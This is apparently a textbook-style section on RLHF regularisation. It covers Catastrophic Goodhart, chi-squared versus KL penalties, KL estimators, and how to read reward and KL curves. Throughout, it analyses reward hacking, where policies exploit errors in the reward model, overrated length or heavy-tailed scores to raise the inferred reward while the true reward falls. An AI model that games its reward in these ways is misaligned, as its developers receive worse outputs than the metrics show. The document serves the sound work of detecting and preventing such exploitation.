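Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that keeping the KL divergence from the starting policy tiny gives no protection when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that some policies then have an arbitrarily high inferred reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but a true reward no better than the starting policy's.

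Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally gives a response with an enormous score. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the starting policy's responses score above $t$, and the new policy gives such responses with probability $10/t$. These responses alone then contribute at least 10 to the average inferred reward. The new policy's KL divergence from the starting policy depends on how small $q$ is.

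| Threshold $t$ | New probability | KL divergence if $q = 1/t^2$ (heavy tail) | KL divergence if $q = e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a heavy tail, the same gain requires less KL divergence as the responses become more extreme, whereas with a light tail it always requires about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also proved that, when the tail is light, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without bound if the error is independent of the true reward and the true reward has no upper limit.

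Current reward models seem to avoid this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores looked roughly normal on most samples. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrates. The highest-scoring one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A developer can also rule out the problem by capping the scores.

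The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. The reassuring result assumes that the reward model's errors are independent of quality, which is probably not true of real reward models. The researchers conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does with imperfect rewards.

### Chi-squared penalties

The KL divergence charges for the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become, so making a rare response a thousand times more likely costs only 6.9 nats each time the policy gives it. The chi-squared ($\chi^2$) divergence charges for the ratio itself:

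$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

For the heavy-tailed case in the last table, the $\chi^2$ divergence is about 100 at both thresholds, so moving probability to more extreme responses no longer reduces the divergence.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining the KL and chi-squared penalties. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. Under the combined penalty, the factor is at most about $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

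The four-reply example shows how much this can matter, since the rare reply D scores 10 but is worth 0. The table applies one penalty at a time, and its last column gives the result when the reward model scores D correctly.

| Penalty | Weight | Probability of D | True reward | True reward, D scored correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 | 89% | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| KL | 2.1 | 7% | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| $\chi^2$ | 1 | 0.6% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
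| $\chi^2$ | 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.30 | 1.31 |

When D's score is wrong, the best weight for the KL penalty is 2.1, but even that gives less true reward than either $\chi^2$ policy. At a weight of 0.5, the $\chi^2$ penalty achieves nearly all of the 1.35 that the KL penalty achieves with a correct reward, so it is not simply more cautious. Either penalty would lead to D if its weight were small enough.

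Laidlaw and colleagues give a guarantee that explains the difference. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between inferred and true reward over the starting policy's responses, and measure each kind of improvement in standard deviations over those responses. Then

$$\text{true improvement} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{inferred improvement} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 0.93. For the $\chi^2$ policy with a weight of 0.5, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.44 in the original units of reward, and the actual gain is 0.60. For the KL policy with a weight of 1, the formula allows a loss of up to 0.55, which is almost exactly the actual loss. The bound is useful only if we know $\rho$, and estimating $\rho$ requires some access to the true reward.

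Huang and colleagues prove a related result for training on recorded comparisons. Their method changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. With enough comparisons, it does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. DPO lacks this guarantee and may need data that cover every policy it could end up with. However, their bound on the gap in performance grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best penalty weight depends on quantities that a developer cannot observe.

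The $\chi^2$ penalty's measured advantage over the KL penalty in RLHF is small so far. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, the $\chi^2$ penalty reached a true reward of 16.94 and the KL penalty reached 16.81. This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the 0.27 by which the KL result varied between seeds.

In tasks with many steps, the choice of what to penalise mattered more. In a simulation of insulin treatment, penalising changes in how the policy chose each dose did not improve on the starting policy, because small changes in dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in the situations the policy reached recovered most of the improvement available from training on the true reward. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot's single reply, but not for an agent that uses tools.

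Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested a $\chi^2$ rule on simulated robots that search for actions with a high inferred reward. Harder search cut the true return by up to 76%, even though the reward models agreed with 75% to 97% of held-out labels. The researchers proved that their rule is the best protection when only the typical size of the reward model's errors is known, and they estimated that size from 100 ranked pairs of plans. The rule was the safest method they tried, but on two robot-arm tasks it kept 86% to 94% of the return of the policy the search started from, so not searching would have been better on those tasks.

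### Reward models in groups and in rounds

Using several reward models could help if they make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen policy on the lower of the scores from their Qwen and Llama reward models. Language-model judges preferred its answers to the starting policy's in 61.4% of comparisons, compared with 66.6% for policies trained on the Qwen reward model alone. Its responses also grew to 728 tokens, so both reward models may have overrated length. This result comes from only two seeds. Bakshi and Bose found that averaging five reward models helped on some robot tasks and hurt on others. In their experiments, labelling the plans that the search produced helped most.

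Repeated rounds of RLHF apply the same idea to language models by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and each new reward model is as good near the current policy as the first was near the starting one, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

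At the peak of the made-up reinforcement-learning curve, the last term adds 1.24 for a second round, 0.73 for a third and 0.52 for a fourth. Wolf and colleagues' gains slowed in a similar way. However, the formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, whereas their most reliable runs restarted from the original checkpoint.

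## Reading reward curves and KL divergence

Developers who train on an inferred reward usually cannot measure the true reward, so they can't see when it peaks. They have to judge a run by the metrics logged at each step, which can all look good while the policy gets worse.

### The quantities in a training log

Mean inferred reward is the reward model's average score for the latest batch of responses. Many programs also record this average after subtracting the KL penalty. Hugging Face's PPO program logs the first figure as "scores" and the second as "rlhf_reward". Anyone who confuses the two can miss a rise in the score when a growing penalty cancels it out.

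For GRPO, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defines the spread of the reward as the standard deviation within each group of responses to one prompt, averaged over groups. The standard deviation over the whole batch is less useful because it also includes differences between prompts, and the reward for each prompt includes an arbitrary constant. It can stay large even when the policy always gives the same answer to a given prompt.

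GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that all have the same score. *Training Metrics*, from the documentation of verl-omni, a library for training diffusion models, recommends tracking the share of such groups. If that share stays above about half, the reward has saturated or the tasks are badly matched to the model. The average spread of scores within groups usually starts falling before the share jumps, so it gives an earlier warning.

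Entropy measures how unpredictable the policy's output is. In the three-reply example, it is 1.03 nats for the reference policy and 1.00 for the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$. According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the program estimates entropy by summing the negative log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so the estimate grows with length. If responses go from 200 tokens at 0.5 nats per token to 400 tokens at 0.4, the logged entropy rises from 100 nats to 160 even though each token has become more predictable. Dividing by average response length, which most programs also log, removes this effect.

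A metric labelled "KL" may not measure the distance from the reference policy. In the documentation for another training library, RLinf's *Training Metrics*, "approx_kl" compares the policy before and after an update, so it can stay tiny throughout a run even if the policy ends far from where it started. The reference policy may also move. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) replace the fixed reference with a running average of the policy's own weights. This improved results on mathematics and search tasks, but a small KL divergence from such a reference doesn't mean the policy has stayed near the original model.

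### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can add up the KL divergence over every possible response, so training programs estimate it from the responses that the policy generates. The obvious estimator is the log-ratio itself, averaged over the samples. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, calls it $k_1$ and compares it with an alternative, $k_3$:

$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = -\log \rho, \qquad k_3 = (\rho - 1) - \log \rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

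The extra term, $\rho - 1$, averages zero over the policy's own responses, because multiplying each response's $\rho$ by its probability $\pi$ gives its reference probability, and the reference probabilities add up to one. Adding it therefore leaves the average unchanged. It also makes every sample's value zero or more, since $\log \rho$ never exceeds $\rho - 1$. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI used $k_1$ to train InstructGPT, and DeepSeek used $k_3$ when it introduced GRPO.

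For the optimal policy in the three-reply example, the two estimators give these values.

| Reply | Probability under the policy | $k_1$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | −1.03 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Average | | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.77 | 0.26 |

Both averages equal the true KL divergence, so both estimators are unbiased, but $k_3$ varies only a third as much. If the policy generates A, A, B and C, the average of $k_1$ is −0.28, which is impossible for a KL divergence, and the average of $k_3$ is 0.47. Neither is close to the true value of 0.32, because four samples are too few.

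The advantage of $k_3$ is greatest when the policy has barely moved. Schulman compared two normal distributions with a true KL divergence of 0.005. The standard deviation was 20 times the true value for $k_1$ and 1.42 times for $k_3$. An estimate with a standard error of 10% would therefore take about 40,000 samples with $k_1$ and 200 with $k_3$. At a true KL divergence of 0.5, the ratios were 2 and 1.7, so the same precision would take roughly 400 and 290 samples.

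#### When $k_3$ fails

Further from the reference policy, $k_3$ can be much worse than $k_1$. Suppose the policy gives A and B once in 10,000 replies each, and C the rest of the time. The true KL divergence is 1.61 nats. For each C, $k_1$ is 1.61 but $k_3$ is only 0.81. The rest of the expected value of $k_3$ comes from the rare A's and B's, for which $k_3$ is about 5,000 and 3,000. In 82% of batches of 1,000 replies, neither A nor B appears and the $k_3$ estimate is half the true value. In the other batches it is several times too high. The standard deviation of a single sample is 58 for $k_3$ and 0.14 for $k_1$.

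Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found the same problem in GPT-2, a small language model they had trained to write positive film reviews. They generated 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, $k_1$ gave 6.76 ± 0.16 nats and $k_3$ gave 6.28 ± 2.54. The problem was worst for prompts that invited a negative review, which the original model often wrote and the trained model almost never did. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of $k_3$ to numerical error, but missing the rarest responses would also lower it.

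Zhang and Ba's remedy uses information that the model has already computed. At each position in a response, they calculate the exact KL divergence between the two models' distributions over the next token, instead of using only the token that the policy chose. The sum over positions is unbiased, never negative and never more variable than $k_1$. In the same test, it gave 6.76 ± 0.11, about as precise as $k_1$ with twice as many responses. Storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so they calculate the most likely tokens' contribution exactly and estimate the rest from one sampled token.

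#### Old samples and clipped ratios

These estimators assume that the samples come from the policy being measured. When PPO or GRPO takes several steps on one batch, that is true only for the first step. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, $k_3$ then estimates neither direction of the KL divergence. In the extreme case where the responses in the three-reply example come from the reference policy, $k_1$ averages −0.33 and $k_3$ averages 0.45, although the KL divergence is still 0.32.

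*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a correction that multiplies each token's $k_3$ by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. Even a new batch may need this correction, because the software that generates text can assign slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model.

Developers sometimes clip extreme log-ratios to stabilise the penalty. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that clipping reduces sampling noise but introduces an error that more data cannot remove. In the three-reply example, clipping the log-ratios to the range from −0.5 to 0.5 lowers their average from the true value of 0.32 nats to 0.17 nats, and more samples would bring the estimate closer to 0.17.

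#### An accurate estimate with an ineffective penalty

An estimator can measure the KL divergence correctly and still be a poor penalty, because training follows the gradient, and an unbiased estimate can still have a biased gradient. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ on mathematics problems with two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They either subtracted the estimate from the reward or added it to the loss as a separate term.

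| Estimator | Where it enters | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| $k_1$ | Loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| $k_3$ | Loss | Biased | Stable |

In the second row, the penalty adds noise but on average does not pull the policy back toward the reference. Such a run can log a KL value and a positive $\beta$ while training with almost no penalty. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes a run like this, in which the KL estimate fell far below zero as the policy drifted away. The last row is the usual choice in GRPO. Its gradient reduces the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, token by token, which also keeps the policy near the reference. In the tests by Shah and colleagues, this choice was stable but gave lower accuracy than $k_1$ in the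 reward.

### Direction and unit

The objective in RLHF uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which papers often call the reverse KL. Near the reference policy, the direction hardly matters because both divergences are close to half the variance of the log-ratio (*Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). In the three-reply example, half the variance is 0.29, and the two KL divergences are 0.32 and 0.33. For the policy that almost always gives C, however, the divergence is 1.61 nats in the usual direction and 6.34 in the other, because the second figure depends heavily on how small the policy's probabilities for A and B are.

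Confusing per-token with per-response divergence causes larger errors. A policy that differs from the reference by 0.02 nats per token differs by 4 nats over a 200-token response, which is about the divergence of best-of-n sampling with 150 responses per prompt.

The conversion also depends on how the program averages. Suppose half the responses have 100 tokens and a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token, while the other half have 300 tokens and 0.03 nats per token. The KL divergences per response are then 1 and 9 nats, which average 5. Averaging over all tokens gives 0.025, and multiplying by the mean length of 200 gives the correct 5. Averaging within each response first gives 0.02, which converts to only 4. A report should therefore give the KL divergence per response, along with the average length.

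The unit of the penalty matters as well as the unit of the log. Zhang and Ba point out that a penalty on whole responses counts the divergence of every later token against each token, while a token-level penalty does not. Two runs with the same $\beta$ can therefore have different objectives.

### Patterns and what they are compatible with

Each of the common patterns has at least one harmless explanation and one harmful one.

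| Pattern | Compatible with | Check that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises and levels off, KL stays bounded | A good policy near its optimum; a policy near the optimum of a wrong reward; a controller holding KL at a target | True reward on held-out prompts at several checkpoints |
| Reward and KL both climb steeply | Fast learning under a weak penalty; exploitation of an error in the reward model | True reward at matched KL; a reading of the highest-scoring responses |
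| Reward rises while its spread or the entropy collapses | A task with one right answer; a single template used for everything; a reward that has reached its maximum | Many responses to the same prompt, with a count of distinct answers and their true reward |
| Reward stays flat while KL grows | Drift caused by noise; an ineffective penalty; movement between responses that score the same | A run with shuffled rewards; a test of the penalty alone; true reward before and after |
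| Reward rises together with length | Fuller answers that deserve a higher score; a reward model that overrates length | True reward of long and short answers to the same prompt; retraining with length removed from the reward |

The first pattern is the one that developers hope to see, and Bou and colleagues made it part of their definition of a successful audit, alongside held-out toxicity and a comparison with training on the true reward. By itself it is weak evidence. If the program adjusts $\beta$ to reach a target KL divergence, a flat KL curve shows only that the adjustment works. The RLHF Book gives the rule from early RLHF:

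$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t), \qquad e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right)$$

Each update can change $\beta$ by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. When $\beta$ is adjusted this way, its curve is the one to watch. If it keeps climbing, the policy needs an increasingly heavy KL penalty to stay at the same distance from the reference policy.

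When reward and KL divergence rise together, a developer can at least check whether the gain in reward exceeds the added KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.05$, ten more nats of KL divergence increase the penalty by 0.5 units of reward. If the mean raw score rises by only 0.2 over the same period, the policy has got worse even on the objective it trains on. The likely cause is the optimiser or the penalty, and a better reward model would not fix it. If the score rises by 3, training is working as intended, but the developer still doesn't know whether the reward is right.

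A reward that stays flat while KL grows can have a similar cause. Once all the responses in each group get the same score, GRPO's advantages are zero and only the penalty acts on the policy. A working penalty would bring the KL divergence down, so if KL keeps growing, that suggests the penalty has no effect. If the scores still differ slightly, GRPO's rescaling can magnify the noise in them and make the policy drift.

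Response length needs a separate check because it affects several of the other curves. If divergence stays at 0.02 nats per token, lengthening a response from 200 to 400 tokens doubles its KL divergence from 4 to 8 nats. With PARED's frozen reward, responses grew longer and scored higher while the policy got worse. A developer can test for this problem without retraining by asking judges to compare long and short answers to the same prompts, and checking whether they prefer the long ones as often as the reward model scores them higher.

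### What the curves cannot tell

Mean inferred reward rises in a successful training run even if the reward is entirely wrong. The optimal policy does at least as well on the training objective as the reference policy, whose KL penalty is zero. The optimal policy's mean inferred reward therefore exceeds the reference policy's by at least $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. This holds for any reward function, including a random one, so a rising curve is evidence only that the optimiser works.

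The height of the curve is no more informative, because it depends on the arbitrary scale of the reward.

Adding the KL curve does not solve the problem, because policies at the same distance from the reference can behave in opposite ways. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but a faulty reward model reverses their order by scoring them 2.2, 0.3 and 0. The table compares training on the faulty scores with training on the true rewards, both at $\beta = 1$.

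| | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the reversed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B and C | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 |
| KL from the reference policy | 0.32 nats | 0.33 nats |
| Rise in the reward used for training | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Entropy | 1.00 nats | 0.44 nats |
| True reward (0.70 before training) | 1.35 | 0.16 |

Someone who saw only the reward and KL curves would probably prefer the second run, which gained more reward at almost the same KL divergence. The two policies differ in entropy, but the difference doesn't show which is better. A policy that gave C 88% of the time, B 8% and A 4% would also have an entropy of 0.44 nats, with a true reward of 1.84.

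Real training runs can also score similarly on the training objective but differ in quality. When Brown and colleagues compared PPO with their own method on summarisation and dialogue, the two scored about the same on the KL-penalised reward, but a language-model judge consistently preferred the answers from their method.

The curves also omit anything that the reward does not measure. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) trained a Norwegian model with scores from another language model, which graded qualities such as correctness and safety but not how natural the Norwegian was. The reward curve would therefore have looked much the same if fluency had suffered. To measure fluency, they had to ask five native speakers, who preferred the model's text to that of a model fine-tuned on machine-translated answers in 67.5% of comparisons.

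#### When KL does give a warning

KL is more useful in the four-reply example, where the reward model scores the rare reply D at 10 although it is worth 0. Training at $\beta = 1$ moves the policy 5.8 nats from the reference, compared with 0.32 when D has the correct score. A policy that gives only A, B and C can be at most about 1.6 nats away, so the policy at 5.8 nats must have started giving a reply that used to be very rare.

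A language model has no such clear limit. Almost every long response, good or bad, is extremely improbable under the reference policy, so a developer can judge a KL divergence only by comparing it with earlier runs that had similar prompts and lengths. The warning can also be absent. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can gain an enormous inferred reward with a negligible KL divergence.

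Tang and colleagues prove a bound that shows which quantity a developer would need instead. The gap between a policy's mean inferred reward and its mean true reward is at most

$$\sqrt{\big(1 + \chi^2\big) \times \text{mean squared error of the reward model}}$$

where the $\chi^2$ divergence compares the policy's responses with those the reward model trained on, and the error is an average over the latter. In the four-reply example, the mean squared error is only 0.1, but $1 + \chi^2$ is 788. The bound is therefore 8.9, which is also the actual gap. A training log contains neither number, and calculating the error requires the true reward.

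### A minimum report for a training run

The main plot shows true reward on held-out prompts against KL divergence from the original reference policy. Plotting reward against training steps instead makes a slow run look safer than a fast one, even if both follow the same curve of reward against KL. For a commercial model, human comparisons or a separate judge must replace the true reward, and the report should say which was used. It should also give the KL estimator, the direction and unit of the KL, any clipping, and the average response length.

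Adding prompts reduces sampling error more than adding responses per prompt. For a true reward between 0 and 1, a bound by Tang and colleagues limits this error, with 95% confidence, to 0.19 for 16 responses to each of 100 prompts. One response to each of 1,600 prompts takes about as much work and lowers the limit to 0.07.

The report should show a separate curve for each training seed, since an average can hide a run that collapsed. Amini and colleagues trained five times with each of two KL estimators, and both the reward and the KL divergence varied widely between runs with $k_1$. Setting a target KL divergence brings different seeds to about the same distance from the reference model, which makes their true rewards comparable.

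Reading sampled outputs reveals faults that nobody thought to measure. Two sets are useful. One contains randomly chosen responses to the same prompts from the start, middle and end of training, and the other contains the responses that the reward model scored highest. The random set shows what users would see. Errors in the reward model are most likely to appear in the highest-scoring set.

The developer should choose the stopping rule before training starts. The rule can be to stop at a KL budget, such as 10 nats per response, or to keep the checkpoint with the highest true reward on a validation set. The second rule requires a final measurement on separate prompts, because the best of many noisy results is usually partly luck. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.05, the highest measurement will be 0.09 too high on average.
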